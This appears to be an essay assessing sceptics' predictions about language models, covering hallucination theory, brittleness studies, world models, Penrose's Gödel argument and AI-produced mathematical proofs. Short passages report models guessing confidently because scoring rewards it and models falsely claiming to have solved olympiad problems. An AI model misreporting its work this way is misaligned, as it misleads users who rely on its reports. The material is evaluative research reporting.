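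Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then solved the twenty-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they gave a small language model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, they collected answers until one led by a fixed number of votes. The result is little evidence of whether the model could have found the strategy itself. But it shows that a system can complete a long chain of steps even if the model inside it makes mistakes, as long as other parts of the system catch them.

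### What next-word prediction leaves open

Next-token prediction describes the form of a model's output and the first stage of its training. In later training with reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer and a program then checks the result. Training makes every token in the successful answers more likely. A token such as "wait" may be a poor guess at how a textbook would continue, but training will reinforce it if it often comes before a useful correction.

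The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear example in its January 2025 paper on the model R1. It trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format, without first showing it worked examples. During training, the model's answers grew longer and it went back over its own steps more often. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model still produced one token at a time, so the training did not redesign it in the way LeCun had asked for.

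LeCun also objected that these models perform a fixed number of computational steps for each token. This is true, and it explains why models did so badly at long sums when they had to answer directly. But each token of written reasoning gives the model another round of computation, which can use the results of earlier rounds. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough 50 per cent time horizon of between 8 minutes and an hour when Astra writes no reasoning. This is much shorter than the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

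A model that produces one word at a time can still plan several words ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it had written the first word of that second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

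They then changed these features to test their effect on the output. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this spoiled the rhyme. The model had therefore chosen the last word early and used it to write the words before it. This is a counterexample to the claim that models cannot plan their answers at all. It doesn't show that they can plan a week's work, because it covers only a single line of verse and the researchers' methods reveal only part of what happens inside a model.

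### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not changed his conclusion. PPC Land reports that at a New York University seminar in September 2025, he repeated his claim that autoregressive models "are doomed". He left Meta soon afterwards and founded a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy, quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

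He writes in his Harvard slides that there is no question that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have memory, plan actions and are safe by design. He argues for learning from video partly because he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as a large language model of early 2024 had received from text.

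This position doesn't depend on the formula, so the evidence against the formula doesn't refute it. Some claims in the slides are now out of date, such as that these models are not good for planning or for using tools. Others held up better in 2026. LeCun pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and that no robot could. METR noted in January that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which could handle software tasks lasting well over an hour, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

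## Hallucination, brittleness and poor generalization

Most of the predictions discussed so far were about what machines would not do. Sceptics have also predicted what kinds of errors machines will make, and these predictions have a better record. The most common are that language models will state falsehoods fluently (hallucination), fail when a task changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent person (brittleness), and do badly on cases unlike their training data (poor generalization).

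*Does Language Model Understand Language?* (Acharjee, Aich and Ali, 2025) makes the usual argument that learning statistical patterns "without comprehending the underlying principles" makes any system "inherently brittle". It adds that larger networks reduce the problem without removing it. The paper's experiments, on a few mostly small models, are weak evidence for this. In a stronger version of the argument, a model has learned what true sentences look like but not what makes them true. This would make little difference on subjects its training text covers thoroughly, but on subjects the text barely covers, the model would still produce something that looks true. Its answers might also change when a question is reworded, and it would have nothing to rely on when a problem is really new.

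This argument is about functional understanding, not consciousness, so it has implications for performance. It could be wrong about whether a particular model lacks such understanding, whether that lack also causes hallucinations, or whether later models will lack it too.

### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain hallucination without mentioning understanding. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

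They connect generating text to a simpler task, which is to classify statements as valid or not. Half of the statements in this task are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. Any language model can do the task, because it gives every statement a probability. We can count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

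err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true share of the text. Both subtracted terms are usually small. The first is small for birthdays, for example, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero. A base model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will therefore generate false ones about twice as often as it misclassifies statements.

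For example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. The model has learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces a date. It has no information about which date is right, so it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true.

The argument also gives a rough estimate of how often base models hallucinate. Alan Turing showed how to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed from the fraction of the sample that occurs exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

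Other errors come from the way a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The theory explains invented references less well. Most publications are mentioned many times, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a high error rate is consistent with a lower bound, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. They may be right, but we can't use a lower bound to predict how many errors to expect above it.

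### How grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, getting over three-quarters of the questions wrong.

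They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and that not answering costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is better to give it. With a 70 per cent chance, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it is better not to answer.

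In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. These are the percentages of SimpleQA questions that each model got right and wrong, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
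| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it would look like a step backwards for every model in a ranking by accuracy. This doesn't prove that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough either. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

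### Rates in 2026

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that scores a model by subtracting the percentage of questions it gets wrong from the percentage it gets right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By October 2026 the best score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

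The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. The lowest rates in October 2026 were 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. But a model can get a low rate by declining most questions. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

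Knowledgeable models can also have high hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in October. It got 68 per cent of questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 per cent wrong, or roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The same calculation from earlier Artificial Analysis figures gives 86 per cent for GPT-5.5. The questions are deliberately hard, so these rates don't show how often people get false answers in ordinary use.

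Progress has been slower on another kind of hallucination, in which a model writes code that relies on a software package that doesn't exist. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that they invented between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages they named, compared with 3.59 per cent for the best model of 2024. None of the five was its developer's strongest model in 2026, so the leading models may do better.

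### Small changes to school mathematics

The best-known evidence for brittleness is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of elementary-school word problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers, then tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem. Average scores were lower than on the original problems, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for a small model from Mistral.

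Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, quoted by Melanie Mitchell in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Scores on such problems fell by up to 65 per cent, and even the reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not genuinely reasoning but reproducing patterns from their training data.

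The smaller drops are less convincing than they look. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, criticized the paper's statistics. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 will typically vary by about 4 points in either direction by chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reanalysed 20 models and found statistically significant changes in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, so some models may have done worse because the arithmetic was harder. Of the eight models, some lost track of what each number referred to, while others made mistakes in calculation.

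Neither objection explains the kiwi results, which are far too large to be chance. But the results vary widely between models, so they don't show how brittle newer models are. *A2RBench* (2026) tested newer models on 1,054 abstract puzzles. GPT-5 solved 38.9 per cent of the original puzzles and 39.0 per cent of automatically generated variants, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored about the same on both. But when the researchers replaced the symbols in a puzzle with different ones, GPT-5's score fell by 17.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6. This kind of brittleness is not new, since GPT-4 had already failed nearly all block-stacking problems when researchers renamed the actions, but it was fairly mild in Gemini 3 Pro.

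### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

Marina Mancoridis and colleagues described a stranger failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They named it after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

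Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it or edit a text to fit it. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

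Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions can show whether a student understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognize a missing rhyme. The researchers conclude that the same questions are a poor test of a model whose mistakes follow a different pattern. This is a reason to distrust models' high scores on human exams, but also a reason not to assume that a model which makes one silly mistake will make the others a person would.

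### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Many sceptics think all these failures come from the lack of a world model. Researchers can test directly whether a network has a world model when the world is simple enough to describe completely. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Some networks trained only to predict sequences therefore learn a world model.

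Some AI systems perform well without an accurate model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a network trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid routes, but the map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues did a similar test with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits by a force between two bodies,

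F = G · m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict forces as well. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted them, and found one that looked nothing like Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

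This is the sceptical argument at its best, because the researchers specified what the network would have to represent and tested for it on a task other than the one it had been trained on. But the network predicted orbits very well without Newton's law, as Kepler had decades before Newton, so the lack of a world model implies little about performance on the original task. The network was also small and trained only on orbits, so we can't assume that large language models represent physics equally badly. However, when Vafa and colleagues asked several leading models of the time to work out forces from a few examples, those models also failed to apply Newton's law, although their training text must have contained it many times.

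### Mitchell on uneven ability

Mitchell, who had earlier criticized AlphaGo's narrowness, uses the term "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. In June 2026 she wrote in The Yale Review that AI systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don't". A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but we can't rely on this with AI. (KataGo's weakness to the ring attack is an extreme case.)

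She suggests that this unevenness comes from training on human language. People explore the world, intervene in it and care about the results, whereas a language model learns by predicting text. She accepts that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, and concludes only that any world models that language models have learned are "not like ours".

The evidence supports that modest conclusion, but most of it is old. Mitchell's examples include the kiwi problems, a drop in GPT-4's programming scores on problems published after its training data ended, and a 2018 network that treated a ruler in a photograph as a sign of skin cancer. They show what kind of mistakes these systems make, but not how often the models of June 2026 made them. Mitchell also doesn't say which tasks the next model will fail at, and if abilities are as uneven as she describes, nobody can infer that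 from the tasks current models fail at. She recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, such as control experiments to find out why a subject gave the right answer.

### Which explanation fits

Models with the same knowledge can hallucinate at different rates, which we would not expect if missing world models cause hallucination. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions of 38.8 per cent of the things they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama declined to answer more often.

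Models also produce falsehoods that they can identify as false. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT could identify 67 per cent of its own mistakes on the paper's test questions, and GPT-4 87 per cent. In *PhantomBench* (2026), six mostly small models made up meanings for non-existent concepts 33.4 per cent of the time, but gave false answers only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the concepts existed. Missing knowledge therefore can't fully explain these errors.

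This is what we would expect if scoring had taught models to answer whenever they can. But scoring doesn't explain why a model lacks a fact in the first place. How often the fact appears in the training text explains that better. Scoring also doesn't explain the mistake on the kiwi problem, which has a definite answer that the model could have calculated. Training statistics plausibly explain that mistake, because schoolbook problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need. GPT-4 also did worse in McCoy's cipher tests when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, which fits the same pattern.

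The world-model explanation best fits failures like the taxi routes. A network could find a way around a closed street if it had learned the street map, but not if it had learned only common routes. The explanation is less useful when the failure it is supposed to explain is the only evidence that a world model is missing. The three explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. For example, better scoring could reduce hallucination quickly without making a model any less brittle.

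### Type, rate and permanence

The sceptics were right about the type of failure, and it was a mistake to expect fluent text to be reliable. Gary Marcus's 2020 lists of GPT-2's mistakes included invented facts and bad reasoning about simple situations, and models still make both kinds of mistake six years later.

Few sceptics predicted a hallucination rate, and the general argument doesn't provide one. It applies equally to Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, yet in the same month, when the models failed to give a right answer, one gave a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time and the other about two-thirds of the time.

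Predictions that these failures are permanent have the least support. Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a trivial counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a system would have little use, so the practical question is how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer those.

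Poor generalization has not proved permanent either, at least on the tests people have devised for it. In autumn 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who had once said that predicting the next word well requires understanding, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". The games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, test one form of generalization. ARC Prize lists these scores from September 2026, which also depend on the software used to run each model:

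| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 3.26% |

All five models had nearly mastered the older puzzles, but only some could handle the games. These scores don't measure how many training examples a model needs, so Sutskever may still be right that models need far more than people do. But anyone who predicted from his remark that language models would fail at unfamiliar games would have been right about DeepSeek's model and wrong about OpenAI's.

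## Mathematics: Penrose's argument and the record since

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued from consciousness, whereas the sceptics who predicted hallucination and brittleness mostly argued from a lack of functional understanding. Unlike Geoffrey Jefferson, he named a task that no computer could perform if he was right: recognizing the truth of certain mathematical sentences. He based the argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

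### Gödel's theorem and the argument from it

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a machine can check whether a proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, for any consistent formal system F that can do basic arithmetic, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in F.

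Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence that a consistent formal system F cannot prove. He gave every statement and proof a code number, which allowed him to write a sentence of arithmetic, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that this proof exists, because F can check proofs by doing arithmetic on their code numbers. F would then have proved that G(F) is false as well, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

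Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. He took a machine to be a formal system in physical form. He reasoned that for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true. He concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Penrose developed a version that starts from the mathematician's own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it, which runs roughly as follows:

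1. Suppose a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound (it leads only to truths), so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. I can therefore see something that F′ can't, so F did not capture my reasoning after all.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that mathematical insight is not computation. He tied such insight to consciousness, which he thought depends on quantum physics in a way no ordinary computer could reproduce. His argument deserves more attention than most because he offered something close to a proof that people can do something computers can't.

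### Why most logicians reject it

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. A mathematician therefore does better than F only if she knows that F is consistent. She may well know this about a simple system. But in Penrose's argument, F has to contain everything she could ever work out, and step 2 assumes she knows all of it is sound. Gottlob Frege thought his logical system for arithmetic was sound, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

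Gödel's second theorem makes this worse for Penrose, because it shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning were such a system, she couldn't prove it consistent either, however confident she felt. Step 2 assumes that she is not in this position, which the argument was supposed to prove.

The argument also requires the machine to be infallible. Mathematicians publish false theorems and correct them later, and a machine could do the same. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, so it does not limit what a fallible machine can assert. A language model can write that G(F) is true and give the usual reasons, though it may be wrong about F's consistency, as Frege was about his own system. Turing had already replied in 1950 that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect was free of such limits.

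Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Penrose, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems that no person could ever solve. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with him that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", but adds that Penrose's speculation about quantum computation in the brain is a separate issue. The brain could work that way even though the argument fails.

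### What the argument would rule out

Even if Penrose is right, the only task he has shown to be impossible for a given machine is proving a sentence constructed from that machine's own rules. Another machine could easily prove that sentence, for example by taking it as an additional axiom.

Mathematicians rarely need such sentences. They can derive nearly everything they publish from the standard axioms of set theory, and a computer could in principle find all of those proofs by going through every string of symbols in order of length and checking whether each is a valid proof. This is hopeless in practice, because with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000. A useful program has to choose promising steps, as a chess program does, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on how well a machine can choose them. Anyone who expected computers to fail at research mathematics needed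 an argument more like the one Dreyfus gave about "zeroing in".

Penrose once offered a practical test, a chess position he had composed to defeat computers, which the newly founded Penrose Institute published in March 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares and not capturing a rook, since a capture would let Black's other pieces out. Futility Closet (2020) quotes James Tagg, the institute's director, who said that a person would soon see this but that a computer would need an enormous number of calculations, "far too many for even today's supercomputers".

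The chess programs of the time did misjudge the position. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that Fritz 13 put Black almost 32 pawns ahead and Houdini almost 25. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the article, nevertheless found the logic of the experiment "not compelling". A program that wrongly evaluates its position as lost can still draw by moving its king back and forth.

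Tagg was also wrong about the amount of calculation. Three bishops can stand on the 32 dark squares in 4,960 ways, and White's king needs only the 32 light squares. With either side to move, that makes 317,440 positions, which is the most a program that recognizes repeated positions would have to check to confirm the draw. Deep Blue examined about 400 times that many every second. The puzzle exposed a weakness in evaluation functions that rely heavily on counting pieces, but not a limit on computation.

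### Olympiads and FrontierMath

In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of their release. Experts marked the written proofs. Every model in the first round scored below 5 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, got about a quarter of the marks. The models usually wrote that they had solved the problems. The results were good evidence that the models could not yet write rigorous proofs at this level.

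Four months later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, like the contestants, and no internet or software tools. OpenAI ran the test itself and had three former medallists mark the proofs. Google DeepMind reported the same score that month, with its answers marked by the olympiad's coordinators. Both companies used experimental systems, so the difference from March is not simply four months of progress on the same models.

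Well-informed people had not expected this. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, partly because nobody could hire enough people to grade long proofs for training. Prediction markets put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2025 at under 20 per cent, though on slightly stricter criteria. Tao's reason was about engineering rather than minds, so OpenAI could disprove it by finding a way to train the model with less human grading.

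Olympiad problems are written for secondary-school students by people who know the answers. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, reaches research level in its hardest part, Tier 4. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the early scores may have been a little too low. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored 58 per cent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that this funding became public only after one of OpenAI's models had set a record on it.

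### Open problems

Unsolved problems avoid one weakness of these tests, because there is no answer for a model to memorize. But someone has to check that they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution.

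Within a year, AI systems were producing new proofs. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* ("Will AI take over research or accelerate it?") reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once for some 88 hours. Mathematicians had already been getting close to a solution, so the model had earlier work to build on. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

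On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried.

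Outside checking of these manuscripts is incomplete. OpenAI withdrew three for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be correct or fixable but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

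Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI also said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they could use the model and replicate the results.

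Later that month OpenAI claimed three more major results. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company released two for experts to study but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that would answer part of another Clay problem. That proof is not useful evidence of what the model can do until outsiders can read it.

The most famous and best-checked result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had not managed to prove it but had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with an internal version of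 Claude.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In early December the Clay institute was still deciding whether to award him the prize. Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC the rules were written "in a pre-AI era".

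### What a verified proof settles

Experts accepted the proof within a day, although nobody could read its 17 million lines. A large part of Lean translates what the author wrote into a very simple formal language, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step of the translation against fixed rules. Mistakes in the large part don't matter as long as the kernel works, because the kernel will reject any step that doesn't follow. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

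The computer can still accept a proof of the wrong statement, or one that exploits a bug. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof:

- Is the statement right? It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
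- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the two and found that it does.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming set theory. The proofs need some such assumption because of Gödel's second theorem. Mathematicians deal with this limit by relying on another system they have good reason to trust, without the special insight into their own soundness that Penrose's argument requires.

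Hindustan Times reports a different outcome for Navier–Stokes, where a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. If so, the computer has verified the result but not the explanation people were trying to learn from.

None of these checks depends on how the author found the proof. The kernel would accept the same file from a mathematician, a language model or an extraordinarily lucky random typist. There are so many possible strings of symbols that random typing has no realistic chance of producing a long proof, so a long new proof is strong evidence that something in the process was good at choosing steps. That supports functional understanding of some kind, but it doesn't show whether Claude had any experience of insight.

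The proof doesn't refute Penrose's argument about Gödel sentences either. According to Xataka, it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis is a theorem of a fixed formal system. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a machine finding a proof within such a system. But anyone who took Penrose to have shown that computers could not do original mathematics now has to explain how a computer produced this proof.

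### What mathematicians say is missing

The most common complaint is that people can't learn from the proofs. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans", although he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that an OpenAI proof simplified the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, who didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that proofs should impart understanding as well as certainty. This complaint is about readers' understanding rather than the model's, and clearer explanations from the model could resolve it without the model being conscious.

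People also usually leave it to mathematicians to choose which problems are worth solving. OpenAI says it gave its model the 4,000 problems. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed those questions itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, so their suspicion remains unconfirmed. Even if they are right, posing a question that one can answer is easier than finding one that changes a field.

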